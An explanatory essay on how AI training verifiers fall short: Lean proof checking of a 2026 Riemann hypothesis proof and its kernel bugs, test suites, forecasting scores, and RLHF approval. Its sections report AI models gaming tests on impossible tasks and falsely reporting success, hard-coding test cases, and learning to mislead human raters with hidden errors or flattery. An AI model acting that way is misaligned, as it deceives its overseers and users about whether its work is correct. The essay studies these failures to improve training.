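People can check a proof or a program without a correct copy to compare it with. A proof checker goes through every step of a proof, and a test suite runs a program on inputs with known correct results. Both make good verifiers for training, but they check less than people usually care about. A valid proof may establish a different theorem from the one its readers have in mind, or one that is true for reasons nobody understands. A program that passes its tests may still fail on other inputs, expose its users to attack or be hard to maintain.

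### How a computer checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checking takes so many steps that a computer generally does it. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and Mathlib is its main library of definitions and theorems.

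A small program called the kernel checks whether a Lean proof establishes its statement. The presentation *Lean* illustrates this with the claim that 3 is odd, which means 3 = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. A proof has to supply k. The kernel accepts k = 1 and rejects k = 2, no matter who or what proposed the value.

The largest test of this method so far concerns the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. The zeros of the zeta function control the distribution of the prime numbers, and the hypothesis is that all of them have a real part of 1/2, except the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. It fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Alpöge published no version in ordinary mathematical language, explaining that the written versions ran to more than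 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four criteria that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out on 12 November in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

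| Criterion | How the Riemann proof met it | What people had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is correct | It is Mathlib's own statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted | Whether a few lines of code express the Riemann hypothesis |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same export file | Nothing mathematical |
| The code proves that statement | Two programs compared the proved theorem with a separate copy of the statement | Nothing mathematical |
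| The proof is valid | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the export file | Whether the checkers deserve trust |

### About twenty lines to read

Only the first criterion required mathematical judgement, and it concerned a tiny part of the code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines of statements that a reader has to go through, or 24 with the list of axioms, the assumptions the proof may use. These lines cover the Riemann hypothesis and four related theorems, three of them about a wider family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

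Mathlib's two-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis is that every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0, except the negative even numbers and 1, has real part 1/2. Small changes can make such statements false. Without the exception for negative even numbers, this one would be false because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not 1/2. In two of the statements about L-functions, changing one "less than" sign to "less than or equal to" would include zeros whose real part is 0.

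The exception for 1 was missing when David Loeffler first announced a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function has to return something for every input, so the construction gave ζ(1) a value that followed from Lean's convention that 1/0 = 0. Nobody had chosen this value, and it was not obvious what it was. If it had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal statement would have been trivially false. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the problem. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) recount in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that the value turned out to be (γ − log 4π)/2, where γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. That is about −0.98, so by luck the first version was equivalent to the correct one.

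The two lines also depend on definitions elsewhere in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT isolated the five statements and everything they rely on, and a checker counted 51,692 declarations (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). This is under 4% of the 1,468,418 declarations in the full proof, but far more than twenty lines. Readers of the short text therefore rely on the experts who vetted Mathlib, though they can also look at what other people have proved from the same definitions. For example, Loeffler and Stoll proved in Lean that ζ(2) = π²/6 and that the zeta function obeys Euler's product formula over the primes, and a wrong definition would be unlikely to satisfy both.

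### Statements that miss their meaning

Buzzard's post on the Xena blog gives a simpler example of a faulty formal statement. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard writes a short Lean version that looks right but allows a, b and c to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it still compiles because Lean checks only that the statement is well formed.

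Nobody could prove this version, so a finished proof is evidence against such mistakes. An AI system built by the company Axiom proved one formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, and Buzzard considers that proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. The relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the exceptional "sporadic" groups.

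A proof gives no protection against a mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove. Suppose someone formalising Fermat's theorem wrote a < 0 where they meant a > 0. No natural number is below 0, so the theorem would be true only because it covered no cases, and a proof would take one line. The checker would accept that proof, and a model rewarded for any accepted proof would be rewarded for this one.

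A formal statement can also be correct but express a different theorem from the paper's main one. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Buzzard, in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who heard only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

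### From a clean build to independent checkers

Compiling a large proof requires little judgement but a lot of computing power. In *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) reports that compiling the Riemann proof took 52 hours on a 20-core machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until the company lent him a machine that could compile it.

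Lean code can compile without errors and still not prove the intended theorem. A library could define its own "RiemannHypothesis" as something trivial, or add the conclusion as an axiom. To rule this out, the Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. Sutherland also found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

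The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The kernel accepted the disproof because it failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions, and an invalid expression in that part made it possible to prove a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same method would have "proved" any statement. An older version of nanoda, the main independent checker, also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. Lean's creator reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the developers wrote a fix within an hour of the bug report.

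A flaw like this allows an exploitable false positive, the kind of verifier error that training can magnify. The danger seems theoretical so far. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to. But AI models have become very good at finding such bugs, and using several checkers helps only if no invalid proof can pass all of them.

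Joachim Breitner therefore supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a checker with a proof of its own consistency. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), this proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so the checker cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. The official kernel checked the proof, and con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm.

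These precautions don't remove the need for trust, but they make it very hard for one mistake to affect every check. The version of con-leche that came with Lean could not process the Riemann proof because it did not support one type of definition. A newer version accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes, and nanoda, which a different programmer wrote in Rust, accepted it in under half an hour.

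### A valid proof that few people can explain

The checks made the truth of the Riemann hypothesis accessible in Christiano's sense, but the reasons it is true are still largely obscure. One dispute shows how easily people confuse its truth with the reasons for it. A critic, Nielsen, read the code from the main theorem downwards and found that a condition meant to express a geometric property was defined as "true". Nielsen concluded that the code contained no proof of the hypothesis.

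Schiller traced all 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items on which the result depends, and confirmed that the empty condition is among them. This does not make the proof invalid, just as mentioning that 2 = 2 does not weaken a proof whose other steps lead to the conclusion. Schiller looked for places where the proof uses information from the empty condition and found none. Nielsen's observation is therefore a warning to anyone who hopes to learn how the proof works from the names in its code, because something with "geometry" in its name may contain no geometry.

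Mathematicians have started to work out an explanation. Two days after the release, Michael Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide written with three AI systems, which he describes in Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The guide derives the hypothesis from thirteen simpler claims but does not prove any of them outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. A shorter formal proof may still be hard to follow.

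Even when a Lean version of a written proof passes the checker, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) is 1. They asked for a Lean version that compiled. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof.

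Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. At one point the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five and has a different proof. They claim only that the Lean code cannot show the written argument to be right, not that the argument is wrong. This matters in training if the goal is a model that explains its reasoning correctly, because a reward for code that compiles would not distinguish a faithful translation of the written proof from one that silently repairs it.

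### Why a finite test suite accepts wrong programs

A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases, but a test covers only one. Suppose a program that identifies leap years is tested on 2000, 2004, 2023 and 2024. If it checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, it passes all four tests but gives the wrong answer for 2100, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

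A program that answers yes or no for each year from 2000 to 2999 can produce $2^{1000}$ possible patterns of answers. The four tests rule out most of them but leave $2^{996}$, only one of which is correct. Adding a test for 2100 would catch the error above but still leave $2^{995}$ patterns. Someone could test this program on every year. But a program that takes two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, and trying them all at a million tests per second would take more than 580,000 years.

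Testers can manage with far fewer because programmers who are trying to solve the problem make fairly predictable mistakes, and good tests target those. A model rewarded for passing the tests may write a program that no honest programmer would, such as one that recognises the four test years and returns the expected answers. Hiding some tests makes this harder, but the model may still find a shortcut that works on the hidden ones.

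More tests would not catch every fault. Testers usually check that a program does what they want, so a program that returns the right results and also copies the user's data to another server can pass. Tests of a program's output cannot measure maintainability at all, because two programs that always produce the same output will get the same test results, even if one is clear and the other is so tangled that nobody can safely change it.

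Proving a program correct would cover every input, including those nobody has tested, but someone has to state what "correct" means. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Programmers face the same difficulty here as mathematicians who formalise Fermat's theorem.

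### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

It is hard to measure how often models cheat on ordinary programming tasks, because someone has to read each passing program to see whether it really solves the task. Measuring is easier when no legitimate program can pass the tests, because a model whose program passes must have cheated, and any report of success must be false.

The rates that Bowkis and colleagues collected, 45% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 29% for GPT-5.5, both come from impossible tasks, but the first counts attempts to cheat and the second counts false reports of success. A model could cheat and admit it, or leave the tests alone and still claim success, so the rates don't show which model is more honest. They also don't apply to everyday work, where a model can often pass honestly. Bowkis and colleagues note that such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder, and impossible tasks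 are the extreme case. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since.

Benchmarks can also include impossible tasks by accident. SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, takes its tasks from problems that developers had reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. As OpenAI explains, each fix came with tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, and the benchmark uses these tests to grade a model's attempt. OpenAI found that some tasks may be hard or impossible to solve, and worked with the benchmark's creators on a cleaned-up version called SWE-bench Verified.

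An impossible task makes honest models look worse than they are in a benchmark, and it can do more damage in training. If one attempt in a group cheats and passes while all the honest attempts fail, GRPO strongly reinforces the cheat and makes the honest attempts less likely. Developers therefore have a reason to look for impossible tasks before training starts, even if a model seems to be making progress on them.

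### Would a maintainer accept the code?

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four software maintainers to review AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks from their own projects. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) and decided whether they would merge each one. According to daily.dev, the share of tasks with an acceptable patch was on average 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests.

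The maintainers' verdicts were not perfect either. METR mixed in human-written patches that it knew to be good. All of these passed the tests, but LeadDev reports that the maintainers approved only 68%. That makes 68% a fairer standard than 100% for judging AI patches. If the maintainers approved 34% of an agent's passing patches, the agent would be doing half as well as the human programmers. METR estimates that, even after allowing for this noise, maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

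According to The Decoder, the objections went beyond style. Many of the rejected patches had serious functional errors that the tests had missed, and did not fix the underlying problem. Others broke unrelated code or were too poorly written to merge.

The tests seldom rejected valid work, so false positives were the main concern on these tasks. For its main analysis, METR sent the maintainers only patches that had passed the tests and counted the rest as failures. To check whether this was fair, METR also had them review 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem for which the tests had rejected valid work.

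The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. Unlike human contributors, they also could not revise their patches after a review, according to METR's summary in Feedbagel's *Study Finds Half of AI-Generated SWE-bench Pull Requests Would Not Be Merged*. A maintainer's comments might have allowed them to fix some of the rejected patches with small corrections. But a reward based on the tests would have given every passing patch full marks and no comments.

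Developers can build some of the maintainers' judgement into the grading. The AI company Cognition did this for FrontierCode, a benchmark it published in June 2026. For each task, a maintainer of the project wrote a rubric that covers six aspects of the code, including whether it behaves correctly and whether it breaks anything that worked before. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours constructing tasks (AI Beat, 2026). Even with that much expert work, a rubric can only list faults that its author anticipated.

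## Can future events supply the answers?

Proof checkers and test suites give a verdict as soon as they have run. A forecast takes longer to check, but the event eventually supplies the reference answer that an expert would otherwise have to write. The ground truth for "Will this happen by next month?" is therefore accessible. But the answer to "What will happen in fifty years?" will come long after training has ended, and no future event will show what would have happened if we had chosen differently.

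### Why an honest forecast scores best

Forecasts are usually probabilities, and a single event can't show whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and it fails, 70% may still have been the best possible estimate. Trainers therefore need a score that favours honest probabilities on average.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes the event has probability $q$ but reports $p$. The expected score is

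$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The report affects only the term $(p-q)^2$, which is zero if $p = q$ and positive otherwise. If the belief is 0.7, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 instead adds 0.2² = 0.04, which raises the expected loss to 0.25.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting your true belief is always the only way to get the best expected score. Some natural alternatives, such as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, are not strictly proper. If you believe an event has a 70% chance, an honest forecast of 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.42, while a dishonest 1.0 gives only 0.30. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, similarly criticise accuracy because it records only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%, so 51% and 99% score the same. The logarithmic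 score, which is log $p$ if the event happens and log(1 − $p$) if it doesn't, is strictly proper but penalises errors more heavily than the Brier score. If an event forecast at 0% happens, the penalty is 1 under the Brier score and infinite under the logarithmic score.

Even an honest forecaster loses 0.25 per question on coin tosses and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance, so Brier scores are comparable only on the same questions. Researchers also report calibration, which is good if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is not enough by itself, as an example from Paleka and colleagues shows. Giving each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Giving five favourites 10% each and the others 0.5% each is less well calibrated, but if one of the five wins, this forecast is more useful and has a better Brier score (0.0085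 against 0.0099).

### Training on past events

Trainers don't have to wait for each event if they use questions that events have settled since the model was built. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, did this as follows:

1. They froze an archive of news articles at a certain date and generated a yes-or-no question about an event that later news should settle.
2. The model in training, Qwen3-32B, read only material published by that date. It reasoned about the question four times and ended each attempt with a probability.
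3. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later news and decided whether the event had happened. It did not see the forecasts.
4. Each forecast received its logarithmic score as a reward, and GRPO reinforced the reasoning behind those that scored above the average of the four.

The training set had 5,120 questions, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025 and horizons of days to several weeks. The test set had 500 questions generated in the same way and 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, all with later forecast dates.

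| Model | Brier, Metaculus | Calibration error | Brier, generated questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Median of seven untrained forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

The untrained model scored barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. After training, it outperformed a model seven times its size. Some of the gain probably came from reporting less extreme probabilities rather than understanding events better, since the calibration error fell by half or more.

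An earlier experiment included a stronger comparison with a betting market. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 10,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket and 100,000 generated ones. After training, seven combined forecasts scored 0.190 on 1,265 later questions (lower is better), compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, then a frontier model. The calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.062. Polymarket's own prices scored 0.151, so training closed about 40% of the gap between the untrained model and the market.

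Such gains could come just from reading more news. To rule this out, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) compared a model trained on real outcomes with one trained on randomised outcomes, and the first made better forecasts.

### How an algorithm can undo a proper score

Both teams led by Turtel dropped GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model's four forecasts are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and events of this kind happen 70% of the time. The table shows each forecast's expected advantage under the logarithmic score.

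| Forecast | Mean subtracted | Mean subtracted, then divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.03 | −0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | 0.44 |

The division makes the most overconfident forecast do best instead of the honest one. The four scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 if the event happens and 0.52 if it doesn't, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence relative to the reward for it.

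*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found the same effect in training. On simulated questions, standard GRPO pushed forecasts to the highest or lowest value allowed and produced a calibration error of 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. In the Polymarket experiment, 39.3% of the forecasts from standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that the distortion can also flatten forecasts or shift probability between outcomes. A proper scoring rule therefore trains a model to give honest probabilities only if the training algorithm preserves the relative size of its rewards and penalties.

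### How AI compares with people and markets

The best AI forecasters are now about level with the best human ones. Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 contest on Metaculus. This gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the summer 2026 contest, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

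On another benchmark, ForecastBench, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on extrapolating from them.

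Markets are harder to beat. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for some questions. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 forecasters scored worse than the price, so they would have done better by copying it. After a correction for the number of forecasters tested, none beat it. AI may still make money from neglected bets. A founder told the blog Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. The blog's post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* suggests that bots profit partly because they can search hundreds of markets a week.

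### What spoils the signal

Using past events saves time, but the answers already exist and can reach the model. Filtering search results by date is not enough to prevent this. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, many results concerned American politics, although the date became strongly associated with politics only after the events of January 2021. The search engine had used later information to rank older pages. A model can also learn outcomes from its training text. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that is given a central bank's statement from 2021 but has already learned that inflation rose afterwards.

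Training can also leak information from one question to another. A model that has already learned who won an election has a large hint when it is later asked who will win the primaries. The Polymarket experiment therefore used each question only once, in date order. But Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained this way practises only short-range forecasting, because it has always just learned about events up to shortly before each question.

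The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If the question appears in a 2025 test with a known answer, the answer must be no, because a yes could not be known until 2026. For this sort of reason, at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another needed no forecasting. Test makers can avoid the problem by keeping only questions that would be settled by the time of the test whatever the outcome, but this removes most questions about the distant future.

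News articles can supply training questions in bulk, as *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) shows, but they mostly report things that happened. One generated question, which hardly anyone would have asked beforehand, was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

Someone also has to decide what happened. A question about whether colds will halve by 2040 could refer to the number of colds or the number of people who catch one. Even when questions are clear, automated resolvers make mistakes, in 1 to 5% of cases in one dataset. If a resolver reverses 3% of answers at random, an event with a true chance of 1% will appear to happen 3.9% of the time, and a model trained with a proper scoring rule will learn to report that higher figure. An event with a 70% chance will appear to happen 68.8% of the time, a much smaller distortion.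 Random label errors are therefore most harmful for forecasts of rare disasters.

A thousand questions may also contain far fewer than a thousand independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the answers to 100 questions all depend on one evenly matched election. A forecaster who answers 50% each time gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. One who answers as if a particular party were certain to win scores either 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5. Among many forecasters, the one with the best score will probably be someone who was certain and happened to be right, and training on these questions rewards that same luck 100 times.

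Finally, a forecast can change the event. Suppose a widely trusted model gives a bank a 10% chance of failing, its customers stay calm, and it fails 10% of the time. The expected Brier score is 0.09. If the model instead gives a 99% chance, customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time, for a score of about 0.01. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the score rewards the model for causing the failure. The derivation above does not apply here because it assumed that $q$ does not depend on $p$.

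A new forecast can't change past events. *Future-as-Label* relies on this and does not test live feedback. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains models on outcomes as they arrive, so the forecasts could change those outcomes if people acted on them.

### The choice nobody made

A conditional forecast answers a question such as "If the central bank cuts interest rates, will there be a recession?" If the bank doesn't cut rates, there is no outcome to compare with the forecast. Betting markets then refund the bets, and trainers have to discard the question.

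Scoring the remaining questions doesn't show what the rate cut caused. In a hypothetical example, the economy is weak in half of all years, and the bank cuts rates in 90% of weak years and 10% of strong ones.

| Chance of recession | With a cut | Without a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Weak economy | 40% | 50% |
| Strong economy | 5% | 10% |
| All years, when the bank decides | 36.5% | 14% |
| All years, if a coin toss decided | 22.5% | 30% |

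Rate cuts help in weak and strong years alike, but recessions follow them more often because the bank makes most of its cuts when the economy is already weak. A model trained only on whether the bank cut rates would correctly learn the figures of 36.5% and 14%. Someone who used those figures to decide whether to cut rates would make the wrong choice.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes asking for separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances and comparing those that differ only in the decision as a possible remedy. This works if the forecaster includes every circumstance that matters, but no outcome can confirm that they have. At least one company tries something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them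 about a year earlier.

A randomised experiment replaces the bank's judgement with the coin toss, so the two groups differ only by chance. Such experiments can also supply training labels. Bereket and Leskovec trained a small Qwen model on experiments in which biologists had altered genes in cells. The model learned to predict whether altering other genes would have a strong effect, and was right 68% of the time on a balanced set of questions.

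Randomised experiments measure average effects. Suppose 60% of treated patients recover and 40% of untreated patients do. The treatment may have helped 20% of patients and harmed nobody, or helped 60% and harmed 40%. Both possibilities produce the same results, however large the trial is. Many historical decisions, such as whether to go to war, also happen only once and can't be randomised.

A simulated world can be run again with something changed. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. They copied a saved game, changed a civilisation's government or gave it 500 gold, and let the game continue, which gave them an outcome for the changed world as well as the original. Models can then be scored on both branches. The pilots covered only these two interventions, and skill in a game with fixed rules and computer-controlled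 opponents may not carry over to real politics.

### Checking forecasts against each other

Trainers can also compare forecasts with each other while the outcomes are still unknown. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) sets out rules that probabilities must obey. The chances of an event and of its opposite must add up to 1. Two wordings of the same question must get the same answer. If one event implies another, the first can't be more likely than the second. For any two events, the chance of both plus the chance of at least one must equal the sum of their separate chances.

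A consistency violation proves that something is wrong with the forecasts. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite 55%. Lowering both by 7.5 points makes them consistent and reduces their combined Brier score by about 0.011, whether or not the event happens. The improvement is certain but tiny because the check doesn't show which outcome is more likely. Forecasts of 1% and 99% would pass in either order.

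Consistency can also connect short horizons with long ones. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, studied forecasts that people had made for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. If the chance of an event is $f$ in every year and the years are independent, its chance over $T$ years is

$$1 - (1-f)^T$$

A risk of 1% a year therefore becomes 63.4% over a century. Someone who gives 1% for both the year and the century is inconsistent, unless they expect the annual risk to fall sharply. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, the formula doesn't show whether the annual estimate of 1% was right.

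### From next month to fifty years

If skill at short-range forecasting carried over to long-range forecasting, fifty-year forecasts could become accessible. A study by Tetlock and colleagues offers some support for this. Experts and other educated forecasters had predicted in 1988 and 1997 which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and in 1997 which borders would change. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on topics where expertise had given no advantage at short range. But the study had few participants, who worked in a hurry, and the researchers had chosen slow-changing topics to give the forecasters a chance.

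Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable AI models forecast better at short range but tended to forecast worse at long range. They asked models for a range of values for quantities such as a Freeciv civilisation's treasury, then correlated each model's rank on general capability with its rank on forecasting. The correlation was +0.67 at 30 turns ahead and −0.42 at 210 turns. The long-range figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02, but forecasts of weekly measles counts from 1928 to 1962 showed the same reversal, from +0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at twenty.

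The more capable models recognised rapid growth but projected it too far ahead. When growth ended, the top of their range was far above the true value. The reversal did not appear with influenza or with simulated series that grew in a straight line, so it seems specific to fast growth that may suddenly stop. On yes-or-no questions about the same game, the more capable models did better even at long range. If the question is whether a treasury will exceed 300 gold, the worst possible Brier score is 1, even if the model expects a million times too much gold. Training on such questions may therefore leave very large errors uncorrected.

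Financial forecasts also show that short-range results can be a poor guide to choosing a model. In *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (2026), a standard method slightly outperformed the new model, Forma, at forecasting one quarter ahead, but Forma was better from the third quarter onwards. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes beat GLM-5.3 on short horizons (56.4 to 48.9) but lost to it on long ones (52.3 to 57.4).

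Training directly on long horizons might be better. Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues (2025) proved in *Temporal horizons in forecasting* that, for models of dynamical systems such as the weather, solutions found on long horizons also work well on short ones, but solutions found on short horizons do worse on long ones. They also proved that long-horizon training is harder. Such training also needs long-term outcomes, which are missing.

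Accuracy on short-range forecasts doesn't settle disagreements about the distant future either. In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted risks to humanity. After 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on those questions and their beliefs about the risks by 2100, so the most accurate forecasters did not share a view that others could adopt.

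Trainers could instead test fifty-year forecasting on questions from fifty years ago. But old predictions are often too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found when it looked for them. New questions about the same period could be precise enough to score, but the training data of today's models already includes the answers. The test would need a model trained only on text from before 1976, and the text that survives from then is far less than the amount used to train today's models.

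## What does a model learn when human approval stands in for the truth?

When no program, answer key or later event can settle whether an answer is right, trainers can still ask people whether they approve of it. This makes approval a tempting reward for essays, advice and research plans. Approval is related to whether an answer is right and serves the person who asked, but it isn't the same thing. Training on approval often improves a model at first, because people tend to prefer good answers to bad ones. With more training, the model can also get better at winning approval for wrong answers.

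### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's choices into a score that training can increase. Developers show raters two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then train a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single score, to predict these choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers need the reward model because people could not judge every answer the original model writes during training.

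If answers A and B get the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the usual formula for the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have scores of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 73%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. The scores therefore rank answers without showing whether any of them is right, and a rater who sees two wrong answers still has to pick one.

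*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between an answer's correctness, its approval by a human rater and its score from the reward model. Training optimizes only the score, which can be wrong because the reward model mispredicts the rater or because the rater misjudges the answer. More human comparisons help reduce the reward model's prediction errors, but they don't correct mistakes that most raters share.

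### Why the remaining errors are the ones raters miss

Suppose a model gives correct answers, wrong answers with an obvious error, and wrong answers with a hidden error. Each round of training removes the answers that raters reject, and the model learns to produce the remaining kinds in their new proportions.

| | Chance of approval | At the start | After one round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
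| Correct | 90% | 60.0% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wrong, obvious error | 10% | 30.0% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Wrong, hidden error | 90% | 10.0% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| All answers that raters accept | | 66% | 86% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that raters accept | | 30% | 70% | 90% |

The model becomes much more accurate, but raters catch a much smaller share of its remaining mistakes. They reject 70% of its wrong answers at the start of training and only 10% by the end. The share falls because training removes most of the errors that raters can see, not because raters become more careless.

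Hidden errors stay at about 14% here because raters accept them exactly as often as correct answers. If raters accepted hidden errors 95% of the time, the errors would outnumber correct answers after 34 rounds, like the exploitable false positives of a faulty verifier. This could easily happen. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long, so a confident wrong answer may do better than a correct one that admits some doubt.

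### Measuring over-optimisation

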